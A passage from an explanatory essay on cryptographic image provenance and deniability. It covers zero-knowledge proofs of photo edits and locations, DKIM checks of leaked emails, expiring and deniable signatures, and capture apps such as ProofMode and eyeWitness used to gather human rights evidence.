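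By 2022 Kang and colleagues could prove edits to pictures of 1280 by 720 pixels. Proving a blur of the whole picture took 82 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory if the proof left out the hash of the original, and 429 seconds and 102 gigabytes if it included the hash. The waiter needs the slower proof, because without the hash nothing connects the secret original to the camera's signature.

Hashing is expensive because SHA-256 scrambles bits with logical operations that translate into a huge number of equations. Kang and colleagues used Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, but when Datta and colleagues tried Poseidon on a one-megapixel picture, their server ran out of memory. In VerITAS, published in 2025, the camera instead multiplies the list of pixel values *v* by a fixed table *A* of random numbers:

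h = Av mod q

This turns the 30 million pixel values for each colour into 128 sums. Proving sums takes little computation, and software can check one random combination of them instead of all 128. Cryptographers believe that nobody can find two pictures with the same sums as long as the pixel values are small, so the newspaper also has to prove that every value lies between 0 and 255.

Datta and colleagues needed 24 minutes and 57 gigabytes to prove the hash of a 30-megapixel picture, but checking that proof took more than three minutes, too long for a newspaper reader. A second version cut the check to 0.2 seconds but raised the proving time to an hour. The edit needs a separate proof. They tested a blur covering a tenth of a picture that had already been reduced to 2048 by 1365 pixels. For the waiter's picture, the steps they measured separately (hash, signature, resizing and blur) would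 add up to nearly an hour and a half.

A more powerful signer could save most of that time. If it signs a commitment to the picture's polynomial instead of an ordinary hash, the newspaper has to prove only the edit, which takes minutes. Computing the commitment took about 20 seconds and 19 gigabytes of memory, which is far too much for a camera, but Apple's servers could probably manage it.

Greiner and colleagues reduced the computation enough to run on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. They also ran two rival systems on the same laptop, using each to crop a 33-megapixel picture to half its size. VIMz, from 2024, builds its proof in small steps. TilesProof-MT, by Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2024), cuts the picture into tiles and proves each one separately.

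| System | Picture and task | Time to prove | Memory | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | 0.016 megapixels, any permitted edit | 5.1 minutes | 2.6 GB for the key alone | 0.5 seconds | 2.7 KB |
| ZK-IMG | 0.9 megapixels, blur | 7.1 minutes | 102 GB | 0.005 seconds | 4.7 KB |
| VerITAS, quick to check | 30 megapixels, hash only | 60 minutes | 72 GB | 0.2 seconds | 28 KB |
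| HyperVerITAS | 33 megapixels, crop | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| VIMz | 33 megapixels, crop | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |
| TilesProof-MT | 33 megapixels, crop | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |

HyperVerITAS is by far the fastest at making a proof for a full-size photograph, but a newspaper makes the proof only once, while every reader has to check it. A million readers would have to download 363 terabytes in total, and each would wait a minute for the result. VIMz suits a newspaper better, even if the proof appears two hours after the picture. HyperVerITAS makes more sense when a single recipient needs the proof quickly, such as a second newsroom that wants to verify a picture before printing it. A variant of HyperVerITAS produces proofs of about 55 kilobytes, but on the same laptop it couldn't handle photographs larger than 8 megapixels.

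HyperVerITAS also appears to have a privacy flaw. It uses the same kind of hash as VerITAS, and the proof, as Greiner and colleagues define it, includes the 128 sums for each colour. Suppose the newspaper blacks out a distant face 11 pixels wide and 11 high, 121 pixels in all. A reader can see every other pixel and subtract its share from the sums. That leaves 128 equations for 121 unknowns in each colour, so any computer can recover the face. This simple attack fails on larger faces because there are more unknowns than equations. The camera could protect small faces by adding a few kilobytes of random data to the picture before hashing it.

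For a crop or a black box, the newspaper may not need a zero-knowledge proof. The camera could sign a list of salted hashes, one for each block of the picture. The newspaper would delete the blocks that show the waiter's face, along with their salts, much as an editor redacts a C2PA manifest. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes signatures that survive cropping, and criticises zero-knowledge proofs as large and slow to check. That criticism applies to HyperVerITAS but not to VIMz. As Datta and colleagues note, such signatures don't survive blurring or resizing, and nearly every news site resizes its pictures.

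Ordinary signing cameras don't yet produce the signatures that VerITAS and HyperVerITAS need. They generally sign a SHA-256 hash of a finished file, whereas these systems need a different hash of the raw pixel values. Compression is also a problem, because a compressed copy would no longer match *x*. Datta and colleagues didn't test JPEG compression as an edit, and they assume a published picture of about 8 megabytes, many times the size of a typical picture on a news site.

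### Proving where a picture was taken

The same mathematics can hide facts in a C2PA manifest. If an editor deletes the GPS position from a manifest, readers can no longer tell whether the picture came from the right country. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes how to replace the position with a proof that it lies within a stated distance of a public point. In soft redaction, the editor's software reads the position from the camera's manifest, makes the proof, redacts the position in the ordinary way and adds the proof in a new manifest.

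Suppose the newspaper wants to show that the woman took her picture within three kilometres of the parliament. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, Δφ and Δλ the differences in latitude and longitude, *E* the radius of the Earth and *R* the permitted distance, the software proves that

sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) ≤ sin²(R / 2E)

Sines and cosines are awkward to express in the arithmetic of these proofs, so Awan and Collomosse approximate them with short polynomials. The error was at most 36 metres in 99% of their tests over distances within a city, and about 1.1 kilometres over a large country. The proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check on a laptop. It occupies 768 bytes, far smaller than the rest of a manifest.

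The proof takes little computation partly because it seems to leave out a check. As Awan and Collomosse define it, it shows that the editor has committed to some position inside the circle, but not that this is the position whose hash the camera signed. A dishonest editor could delete a position in another country, commit to one beside the parliament and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the proof would also have to recompute the camera's hash from the secret position. That hash is normally SHA-256, which would take tens of thousands of equations, while the distance test needs only 334. The extra check would make the proof considerably slower, though probably still practical because a GPS position is much smaller than a photograph.

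Repeated proofs can also reveal where the picture was taken, as Awan and Collomosse acknowledge. If a service answered any question of the form "was it within this circle?", the police could choose each circle to halve the remaining area. About 18 answers would narrow a city 20 kilometres across to a square 40 metres wide. Newspapers could narrow the area by accident if one proved that the picture was taken near the parliament and another that it was taken near the railway station. The woman should settle on one circle and let everybody use the same proof.

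Awan and Collomosse also apply their method to faces. A person registers a list of 512 numbers that describes their face, and the registry can prove in about seven seconds that a face in a picture is close to that description, without revealing the list. This is meant to help people control the use of their likeness, but it could also help the police, who could submit the face of the man in the green jacket and learn which registered person he resembles. The match might well be wrong, because the most accurate of the five face-recognition models Awan and Collomosse tried wrongly matched about 1.2% of pairs of different people. At that rate, a search of 100,000 registered faces would return about 1,200 wrong matches.

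A third use protects the fingerprints that help readers find a manifest after a website has removed it. A forger can copy the invisible watermark from a genuine photograph onto a fake, so that a search for the fake's history returns the genuine picture's manifest. The recovery service can expose this by comparing the fake's fingerprint with the stored one, and a zero-knowledge proof lets it do so without revealing the stored fingerprint. The comparison caught all 2,000 simulated forgeries with the best fingerprinting method, but only 21% with the worst. The service has to make a new proof for each search, so it learns the fingerprint of every picture readers ask about.

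### Crops, forgeries and deniability

A newspaper can mislead readers using only permitted edits. In an example from Datta and colleagues, somebody crops Alice out of a photograph of her and Bob, then claims that Bob was alone. An editor who sympathised with the man in the green jacket could put a black box over a bottle in his hand, and one who didn't could crop out the policeman chasing him. Both proofs would be valid, and readers couldn't ask to see the rest of the picture. A stricter list of permitted edits would help a little, for instance by limiting how much of a picture a box may cover. Naveh and Tromer suggest also limiting the number of edits, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

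The woman's anonymity depends on which version of the proof the newspaper uses. VerITAS normally shows readers the camera's public key, which could link the picture to others she has taken. Datta and colleagues explain that the newspaper can move the key into the secret part of the proof, so readers learn only that some certified camera signed the original. But if the maker later revokes that camera's certificate, readers can't tell that the picture is affected. Naveh and Tromer would attach a hash of the camera's key to every version of the picture. Readers could then check for revocation, but they could also group all the pictures the camera had taken, unless it used a new key for each one.

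A forger who gets a genuine camera to sign a false picture, as Horshack and Buchanan did, can make a valid proof about it. This may be safer for him than publishing the signed file, because an expert who had the original might find the pixel pattern of a screen or the watermark of an image generator. The forger can shrink the picture until such traces disappear, prove that he only resized it, and keep the original to himself. A valid proof is therefore never stronger evidence than the camera's signature behind it, and sometimes it should be given less weight. A court could reasonably insist on seeing the original in private before relying on such a proof.

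The proof makes denial harder for the people who remain visible. When the only signed version was in the newspaper's archive, the man in the green jacket could say that an editor had pasted him into the published picture. The proof rules that out, and nobody has to release the archive copy. The black box covers the waiter's face but not his apron or the name of the café above the door, so the police can still identify him if they know who was working that afternoon. He can't plausibly say that the newspaper invented the man in the doorway, either.

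## Signatures that can be denied

Email had signatures that senders couldn't deny well before photographs did, mostly by accident. Engineers added the signatures to stop spam, but they also let anyone who steals an email prove that it is genuine. Cryptographers have since designed signatures that convince the recipient but are of little use to a thief, and some of these designs might work for photographs.

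### How strangers checked the Podesta emails

Early email had no check on the sender, so a spammer could pose as a bank. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending company's server signs each outgoing message, including the text and most of the headers, such as the sender and the date. The recipient's server looks up the company's public key in the domain name directory and checks the signature. Delivery usually takes minutes, but the signature stays in the mailbox as long as the email does.

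At first the signatures were too weak to prove much. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and several other companies used keys so short that he could crack one within hours on rented computers. The companies switched to longer keys, which stopped the forgeries and made each signature lasting proof.

In October 2016 WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign refused to confirm they were authentic, as Fortune (2016) reported, and former national security officials warned that Russian hackers also release convincing fakes. One email appeared to show that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign a debate question in advance. Brazile suggested that somebody had doctored it.

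Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) checks that email with a free add-on for an ordinary mail program and finds a valid signature from the campaign's own domain. Adding a slogan to the top of the message made the check fail. The post offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed. In *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, Levine (2016) reports testing a couple of other leaked messages and finding their signatures valid.

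Many of the emails remained unproven. *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*, from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, reports a test of nearly 23,000 of them, in which about a quarter passed and another quarter failed. The other half presumably had no signature to check. A failed check is only weak evidence of tampering, because some mail servers add or remove spaces in transit and old public keys disappear from the directory, as ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains.

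Even so, once thousands of the emails had passed signature checks, few people could believe that WikiLeaks had invented the collection. A forger could still have slipped a few fakes among the unsigned messages, and the genuine emails would have made the fakes more believable. The same could happen if a thief leaked a private photo library in which only some of the pictures were signed.

Companies that replace their keys don't remove the proof, because other people keep copies of the old ones. Errata Security printed the campaign's public key on its page for this reason. In 2020 a researcher used a saved copy of a retired Google key to verify an email from 2015. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a public collection of about a million such keys, which its organisers have used to verify old leaks.

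### Publishing the old keys

In 2020 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked Google to replace its email signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a signed 2016 email from any Gmail user, so a valid signature on an old email would prove almost nothing. New emails would keep their spam protection. *DKIM* (diziet, 2023) credits Green's article and announces a free tool that automatically replaces and publishes keys for people who run their own mail servers.

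The main objection to making old keys public is that journalists would lose a tool for checking leaks, and a politician could more easily deny a genuine email. ProPublica used DKIM to check emails from Marc Kasowitz, then Donald Trump's lawyer, and the Associated Press has released its own checking software. Green replies that signing everyone's mail by default rewards thieves and blackmailers. He concedes that mainly political actors have used the signatures so far, sometimes against people who arguably deserved it, but warns that innocent people will suffer too. People who want to be held to an email can sign it deliberately.

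That is a good answer for private mail, since hardly any customers asked for these signatures or know about them. It is less satisfying for public affairs. Police can get a mailbox with a warrant and testify about where they got it, but a reporter with an anonymous leak usually has no help from the provider, and politicians are unlikely to sign emails that would embarrass them.

Another objection is that someone may get a signed email timestamped before the key is published. If a timestamp service certifies in June that the signature existed, publishing the key in July doesn't help the sender deny sending the email. Green thinks this matters little for email, because the usual thief breaks into a mailbox and copies years of old messages at once.

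### KeyForge and signatures that expire

Green had already worked on a more thorough solution. Specter, Park and Green (2019), in *KeyForge*, set out to keep DKIM's protection against spam while preventing thieves from proving that stolen emails are authentic. Simply replacing keys more often is awkward, because administrators often change them by hand and other computers keep old directory entries for a while. KeyForge therefore uses one public key for two years and derives a tree of private keys beneath it, for years, months, days and quarter-hours. At the bottom there are

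2 × 12 × 31 × 96 = 71,424

signing keys, including a few for dates that don't exist. A server that sends an email at 14:12 allows 15 minutes for delivery, so it signs with the key for the quarter-hour that contains 14:27. It publishes that key at 14:35, five minutes after the quarter-hour ends, in case some clocks are slow. From then on, anybody can produce the same kind of signature on any text, and nobody can tell the forged signature from a real one.

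The tree keeps the published data small. Anyone who has a day's key can compute all 96 keys below it, and a month's key gives the keys for all its days. With four levels of equal branching, the published keys average about 4 kilobytes over the two years, compared with 4.5 megabytes for a plain list. Specter and colleagues used the Podesta emails to check whether 15 minutes was long enough. Of 48,246 messages with readable delivery times, 47,349 (98%) had arrived in under 12 minutes.

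The faster of the two versions signed an email in 0.13 milliseconds, compared with 0.93 for the usual DKIM signature. Checking the signature took 0.13 milliseconds instead of 0.05, but that is still trivial next to the time a server spends receiving the message.

Senders have to rely on their provider to keep publishing keys. A second design, TimeForge, removes that dependence by attaching a zero-knowledge proof of an either-or statement to each email:

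the sender's server signed this email, or I hold a trusted timestamp from after the deadline

No such timestamp exists before the deadline, so the proof convinces the recipient that the server signed. Afterwards, anyone can get one and make the proof. Making the proof takes about 25 milliseconds, which is slow for a busy mail server.

Neither design helps against a thief who watches a mailbox live and publishes each email within minutes. For that case, Specter and colleagues propose letting recipients request forged emails addressed only to themselves, so anyone with access to the mailbox could have forged what they publish. Collins and colleagues point out that the sending server might log these requests separately from real emails, and a court could demand the logs.

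### Off-the-Record messaging

With DKIM, the sender has to wait for deniability. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer showed in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (2004) how two people who are both online can have it immediately. They wanted online chat to work like a private conversation, where the listener knows who is speaking but can later offer only his own word as evidence of what was said.

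Suppose the woman who photographed the protest is chatting with her editor. Their apps first agree on a secret number. Using the public numbers 23 and 5, her app picks 6, computes the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8, and sends it. The editor's app picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder for 5¹⁵. Each app then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

19⁶ mod 23 = 2 and 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

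Both now have the secret number 2. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19, and when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has a practical way to find the secret from them.

Her app turns this secret into a key *K* and attaches a code to each message *m*:

t = MAC(K, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a code computed from a message and a secret key. *Signing Right Away* uses this kind of code to protect pixels on their way from the sensor. Here, the sender and the editor share the key *K*. The editor's app recomputes the code and checks that it matches the one sent with the message. If it does, the editor knows the sender wrote the message, because only the two of them have *K* and he didn't write it. The police can't draw the same conclusion, because the editor could have computed the code himself.

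Her app signs only the first number it sends, to show the editor that he is talking to her. It does not sign her messages. Once he has received them, the app publishes the old authentication keys, so that even strangers could have made the codes that authenticate the messages. The encryption is also deliberately easy to tamper with. Someone who guesses the wording of a message can change it into another of the same length without knowing the encryption key.

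### What a judge must be unable to tell

The formal definition of deniability asks whether the recipient could have produced the whole conversation alone. Write *T* for the record that the editor holds after a real chat, and *S* for a record that a program can make from his own secrets and the woman's public key. The chat is deniable if such a program exists and, for every judge *J*,

|Pr[J(T) = 1] − Pr[J(S) = 1]| ≤ ν

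where *J* = 1 means that the judge declares the record genuine, and ν is a small number. The judge may use any test, including a computer's, but must be about as likely to accept the invented record as the real one.

Older definitions usually give the judge only the cryptographic data. Collins and colleagues also include the recipient's phone, the server's records and anything else the judge might know, and they let ν depend on how much doubt a court will tolerate. They conclude that Signal isn't deniable for most people by this standard, because its server normally checks who is sending a message and few recipients have the skill to alter messages stored on their phones. The sender can therefore claim that a chat is forged only if the recipient is a plausible forger. Collins and colleagues suggest that Signal let everyone edit received messages in the app.

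A dishonest recipient can also get round the protection. Many phones can attest to the software they are running, so he could have his phone certify that it received the messages through an unaltered app. The sender would see nothing unusual. He could also photograph the messages on his screen with a signing camera. The signature would prove only that a screen displayed those words, but many people would probably accept it as proof that the sender wrote them.

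### Designated verifiers and rings

Off-the-Record needs both people to exchange numbers before the first message, but a designated-verifier signature can be part of a single file if the signer knows who will check it. Suppose a homeowner sends her insurer a picture of a flooded kitchen. Her phone attaches a proof that either the phone or the insurer signed the picture. The insurer knows that it didn't, so it is convinced that the phone did. Anyone who steals the file has to consider that the insurer might have made it.

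A ring signature extends this to any group, by proving that one member signed without showing which. In a simplified version, each member publishes a function that anyone can compute but only that member can reverse. Call the homeowner's function *f* and the insurer's *g*. To sign a picture whose hash is *h*, a member must find two numbers *a* and *b* for which

f(a) + g(b) = h (mod 1000)

Suppose *h* is 730. The homeowner's phone picks *b* at random and finds that g(b) is 312. It then needs f(a) to be 418, and uses its private key to find the right *a*. The insurer could instead have picked *a* at random and used its own private key to find the right *b*. The finished pair doesn't show which of them made it. In a real system the numbers are so large that nobody without one of the private keys could find a pair that works.

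A ring of only the signer and the recipient therefore works as a designated-verifier signature. Borisov and colleagues suggested using one for a first email to someone who is offline, but warned that it gives less privacy than their chat protocol. A stranger can check a ring signature and learn that one of the two people made it, but can't check the chat protocol's authentication codes while their key is secret.

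Larger rings can protect a photographer. If 40 accredited photographers form a ring, a newspaper can show that one of them signed a picture without revealing which one. But if all 40 keys are inside cameras that sign only what they record, the ring doesn't help the man in the green jacket deny the picture. He can deny it only if the ring includes somebody who could have faked it.

### Whether jurors and judges care

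Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, asked 1,200 people to imagine they were jurors in a governor's bribery trial. The prosecution's evidence was a screenshot of a chat, which the governor said was fake. Some participants heard no other defence. Others read cryptographers' testimony that the app leaves no proof of who wrote a message, or learned about a tool for forging screenshots, which some could try.

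About two-thirds of those who heard only the denial believed the screenshot, although 70% of participants had faked one before or thought they could. In each group that also received evidence supporting the denial, at most 26% believed the screenshot. Trying the forgery tool was significantly more persuasive than reading the experts' testimony. The effects are large, but the jurors had no witnesses or bank records to consider, and Reitinger and colleagues acknowledge that a denial without evidence may look suspicious in a courtroom.

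Most people don't understand deniability or want it for their own messages. For *Cryptographic Deniability* (2023), Yadav, Gosain and Seamons surveyed 664 Americans and showed them the explanation from Off-the-Record's website. Only 0.6% interpreted it correctly, while about 65% wrongly thought they had understood it. When asked what they wanted from online communication, 60% chose only messages that a recipient can prove to others, and 13% chose only deniability.

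Yadav and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about a friend who claims that another friend has insulted them. Nobody trusted the spoken claim unconditionally. When the friend showed them the chat on his phone, nine believed it completely, even if he had a history of lying.

Courts have hardly considered the question. Yadav and colleagues found 228 US cases involving WhatsApp chats, which use the same deniable cryptography as Signal, and no lawyer in any of them had raised the chats' deniability. Collins and colleagues read 341 Swiss decisions that mentioned WhatsApp, 140 of which involved chats used as evidence. Authorship was disputed in two of those, and the judges did not reject the chats in either. In one, a woman said somebody might have altered the messages or the sender's name, but the judges found this unconvincing and refused to have the phones examined. In the other, a man blamed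 an impostor with a new phone number. The judges thought the content pointed to him and that such a trick would have taken "Machiavellian" cunning.

The lawyers in these cases never made the technical argument, so the cases offer little evidence of how judges would respond to it. Reitinger and colleagues' results suggest that it might persuade jurors if an expert explained it or, better, let them forge a message themselves. But a defendant would have to pay for the expert, and the other side could respond with phone records and witnesses.

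A more modest case for deniability doesn't depend on winning trials. In *Value of deniability*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, dkg (2014) asks designers only not to "make things any worse than they already are". A permanent signature makes things worse because it takes away the chance to dispute a message or photograph.

### Why public proof rules out denial

Yadav and colleagues write that no system can give a sender deniability and a recipient public proof for the same message. The reason follows from the formal definition and applies equally to photographs. Let *V* be a check that anyone can run on a picture, with *V* = 1 if the picture passes. Every genuine picture passes. For the check to be meaningful, a forger without the camera's key must have at most some small chance ε of passing.

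If the picture is also deniable, some program without the camera's key can produce fakes that no judge can distinguish from genuine pictures by more than ν. But *V* is one of the possible judges. It accepts genuine pictures with probability 1, so it must accept the program's fakes with probability at least 1 − ν. The program is then a forger, and its chance of success can't exceed ε. Together these give

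1 − ν ≤ ε, or ν + ε ≥ 1

If forgers succeed at most once in a thousand attempts, ν is at least 0.999, so a judge can nearly always tell the real picture from an invented one. The argument doesn't depend on how the signature works, so future cryptography can't change this.

The designs for email and chat avoid the contradiction by giving the forging program something the public doesn't have when it checks a message. In Off-the-Record this is the recipient's secret, and in KeyForge it is a key that everyone gets later. A system can also prove one fact while leaving another deniable. For example, a signature can show that a picture is real without showing who took it. But the man in the green jacket wants to deny the same fact that the newspaper wants to prove, so only a limit on who can check the picture, or for how long, could help him.

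### Pictures for an insurer or an editor

These tools come from email and chat, so their value for photographs is partly inferred by analogy. But if the teacher sends her partner an intimate picture through Signal and the file keeps its C2PA manifest, anyone who obtains the file can verify its signature, and Signal's deniable cryptography protects only the messages around it.

A designated-verifier signature suits the flooded kitchen well, because only the insurer needs to know that the damage is real. A hacker who steals the insurer's files gets pictures of people's homes but no signatures that would convince a buyer. Until recently this protection would have been much weaker, because the picture itself was hard to fake even though the insurer could forge the signature. With image generators, the insurer could plausibly have made both.

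The tradeoff is that if the insurer later accuses the homeowner of fraud, it can't use the signature to prove to a court that she sent the picture. It can still offer upload records and testimony from its staff, which judges would probably accept, since they already accept chat messages on weaker grounds.

The woman at the protest could likewise make a proof that convinces only her editor. The editor would know that a certified camera took the picture, and could keep the file without keeping a proof that would convince the police. Readers would still have to trust the newspaper, and the police could still believe the picture because they think the editor is unlikely to be a forger, much as the Swiss judges did with the chats.

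When she photographs the police charge, she may not know which editor will want the picture. Her phone could keep an ordinary signature locked in its secure chip and make a separate proof for each recipient later. But an officer who seized and unlocked the phone could use it to make a proof for himself or a judge. If the phone kept no such signature, she could prove the picture only to recipients she had chosen in advance.

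The man in the green jacket has no say in this. The photographer chooses the verifier, and she could choose his employer. This kind of deniability also doesn't protect anyone from the verifier, because the verifier is the one person the signature convinces.

### Photographs with expiring signatures

Apple's signature is meant to last. If a camera maker instead published each day's signing keys after 30 days, readers could check the protest picture of 1 December 2026 until the end of the month, which covers most of the time when people argue about a news photograph. If the teacher's former partner posted her picture two years after she sent it, the key would already be public, so anyone could have made the signature.

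A timestamp can defeat this more easily for photographs than for email. Somebody only needs to record the signed file with a timestamp service or in a permanent register during those 30 days. C2PA already recommends a timestamp that covers the camera's signature, so an expiring system would have to leave that timestamp out by default.

News archives and political opponents would probably record any important picture within days of publication, so the protest photograph would stay provable. Pictures that nobody published or recorded in time would become deniable. Many people would choose something close to this, but it doesn't protect against a blackmailer who plans ahead, because he can get a timestamp without showing the picture to anyone.

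Old signatures also keep some value as evidence after the keys are published. If 20% of real photographs carry an expired signature but only 1% of fakes do, because few forgers bother to add one, the signature still multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 20. It stops being evidence only when forged signatures are about as common on fakes as genuine ones are on real pictures. A camera maker could help bring this about by giving everyone a simple tool for signing any image with an expired key. Reitinger and colleagues' results with jurors suggest that such a tool would also make the denial easier for ordinary people to believe.

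Deniable signatures would most hurt people who have to hide a picture before they can use it. Suppose the woman who photographed the policeman breaking the marcher's arm hides the picture for five years, until a new government opens an inquiry. By then the keys are public, and the policeman's lawyer can say that anyone could have signed the file. She could have preserved the proof by having the signed file timestamped within the first month, but only if she knew about the deadline and had a safe connection. A proof addressed to her editor would be no better, since the editor may have died or lost the public's trust. If strangers may need to check the picture years later, she needs an ordinary public signature, which means the people in the picture can no longer deny it.

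## Capture apps for human rights evidence

It can take years before a court is willing to look at footage of an atrocity, so human rights groups needed lasting proof that it was real long before Leica or Apple sold a signing camera. They also knew from the start that this proof could put activists at risk. In February 2013, WITNESS wrote in its *Secure SmartCam* series that repressive regimes find activists using the same information that journalists and judges use to verify a human rights video.

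### From InformaCam to ProofMode

Later that year WITNESS and the Guardian Project released InformaCam, an Android app for filming abuses. Besides the time and place, it recorded movement, air pressure, temperature and light, and noted nearby WiFi networks and active Bluetooth devices, as *InformaCam app 'to help verify citizen media more securely'* describes. These readings can be checked against one another, so someone who fakes a GPS position in the mountains also has to invent the right air pressure and plausible WiFi networks. The app then signed the file, encrypted it and sent it to a server run by someone the user trusted, according to the Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*.

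Gregory (2014) argued for collecting such data at the moment of filming, because the same footage may have to convince a newsroom within hours and a court years later. But the Guardian Project came to think its app was too complex, and people had to remember to open it during a crisis. Its replacement, ProofMode, runs in the background and collects proof for pictures taken with the phone's ordinary camera. The original design leaves the picture unchanged and puts the metadata in a separate file, along with a hash and a signature in PGP, an old and widely used system for signing files and email. The user needs no account and chooses who gets the proof.

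The separate file would suit the woman at the protest because she could post her picture without it and send the proof only to her editor. With C2PA, she would first have to strip the manifest from the public copy. However, the Guardian Project decided against encrypting the proof, so an officer who unlocked her phone could read it. If the app reused one PGP key for every picture, the key would also link her proofs to each other.

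### eyeWitness to Atrocities

The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, launched the eyeWitness to Atrocities app in 2015. The app hashes each recording as the user makes it. After upload, the system hashes the recording again, compares the two hashes, and logs everyone who opens the file from then on. The Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021) explains that the record of who has held the footage must have no gaps if the footage is to stand up in court. LexisNexis, a legal data company, hosts the server, and the system encrypts uploads.

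| | InformaCam | ProofMode | eyeWitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded with the picture | Time, place, sensor readings, nearby WiFi and Bluetooth | Time, device and network data, and place if the user allows it | Time, place, sensor readings |
| Where the data goes | A server the user trusts | Nowhere until the user shares it | The eyeWitness server, if the user uploads |
| Who can read it | The user and the chosen recipient | Anyone who unlocks the phone or receives the proof | The user, then eyeWitness and its reviewers |

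According to the Bar Association, the proof depends on comparing hashes and on a log that eyeWitness keeps. A stranger who finds a copy of the footage online therefore has to ask eyeWitness whether it is genuine. This is inconvenient for journalists, but it gives the people in the footage some of the protection that the insurer's private signature gave the homeowner.

Users can remain anonymous, and the app can then act as the witness in place of the person who filmed (MediaShift, 2016). Anonymous footage is probably more useful for starting an investigation than at trial. openDemocracy's *A rights-based approach to technology* points out that courts and similar bodies have never let witnesses testify without identifying themselves to some authority.

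People still do most of the work. By June 2025, users had made more than 85,000 recordings and reviewers had spent more than 55,000 hours on visual evidence, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025). That is roughly 39 minutes per recording. The organisation had turned the material into just over 100 legal dossiers for bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

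### Mass graves in South Kivu

Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* describes a 2018 trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the first anywhere in which a court admitted photographs from the eyeWitness app. The case concerned attacks by a rebel militia, the FDLR, on the villages of Lumenje and Kamananga in the east of the country in May 2012. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) gives the death toll as 48. In July 2017 a lawyer for the victims went to the villages and filmed mass graves. A military court tried two commanders the following year and sentenced both to life in prison for crimes against humanity.

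The metadata showed when and where the lawyer had filmed, and the hash and access log showed that nobody had altered the footage since. Pictures of graves look much the same everywhere, so the location was important for tying these graves to these villages. But the lawyer filmed in 2017, five years after the attacks, so the metadata could not show who had killed the people buried there, and the court needed other evidence to establish that.

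It is also unclear whether the court would have rejected the same video from an ordinary camera. The lawyer could have testified about where they filmed it, and neither WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* nor *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* mentions the defence claiming the video was fake. Irwin reports in *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* that campaigners had already trained judges and lawyers to recognise authentic digital images. The case shows that a court will accept this kind of proof, but not whether the proof would withstand a determined denial.

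### The case for signing

People on Twitter accused Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian, of lying about where he was. He then used Truepic, a commercial capture app, to film a 56-second video asking President Trump to send international observers to Idlib province, and posted it with a link to a page verifying the time and place. Al Jazeera and other large networks trusted the video and distributed it. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a study of capture apps based on 21 interviews, tells his story and sets out fourteen dilemmas.

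A government that wants to deny an atrocity has spokesmen and official records, and newspapers will report what it says. A teenager in a war zone has only his word, but signing his photographs gives him evidence that doesn't depend on his reputation. If activists give up signing because it is dangerous, the police may still use it. WITNESS found that Amber, one of the companies it studied, worked mainly with American police forces, putting hashes of body camera footage on a blockchain. In a dispute over who struck first, only the officer would have verified footage if the protester had stopped signing.

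That is a strong argument for making the tools available to everyone. But they suited Najem unusually well, because he had 25,000 followers, filmed under his own name, and wanted the world to know where he was. A witness in hiding needs people to believe the picture without learning who took it or where.

### How the proof exposes photographers and witnesses

WITNESS compares signed footage to printed pages. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of faint yellow dots that identifies the machine, and such dots were among the clues that led investigators to Reality Winner, who leaked a secret American report in 2017. Capture apps can record far more. Most of those in the WITNESS study collected the phone's model, unique identifier and position. A list of nearby Bluetooth devices, like the one InformaCam made, could also reveal whose phones were near the photographer's. At the protest, one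 of those phones might belong to the waiter in the café doorway, whose face the newspaper hid.

Some developers responded by collecting less. Truepic left out the device fingerprint because it added little proof and could identify the phone. It let users share their exact location, only their city, or no location, and advised people at risk not to photograph their own faces or the inside of their homes. Yemeni activists using Tella, an app designed for people in repressive countries, were so frightened of the metadata that they turned it all off, which left them with encrypted pictures but without much of the proof that the pictures were real.

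Tella's developers also had to choose between safety and convenience. The app once added metadata to pictures from the phone's ordinary camera, as ProofMode does, but stored that data unencrypted. The developers disabled the feature after Tella's partners objected. After that, an activist who opened the ordinary camera in a panic got a picture without the added metadata. Just having such an app on a phone can also cause trouble at a checkpoint. One Arabic guide to Truepic advised people to delete the app before reaching a checkpoint and reinstall it afterwards.

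WITNESS returned to the subject in July 2026 with *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which works through seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one in which a human rights group documents war crimes. The group's staff remove their names from footage of a conflict zone, but the manifest still identifies the signing software. The group uses the same software to publish under its own name in safer countries. An intelligence agency searches a public index of manifests, finds the match and already knows which group has people in the area.

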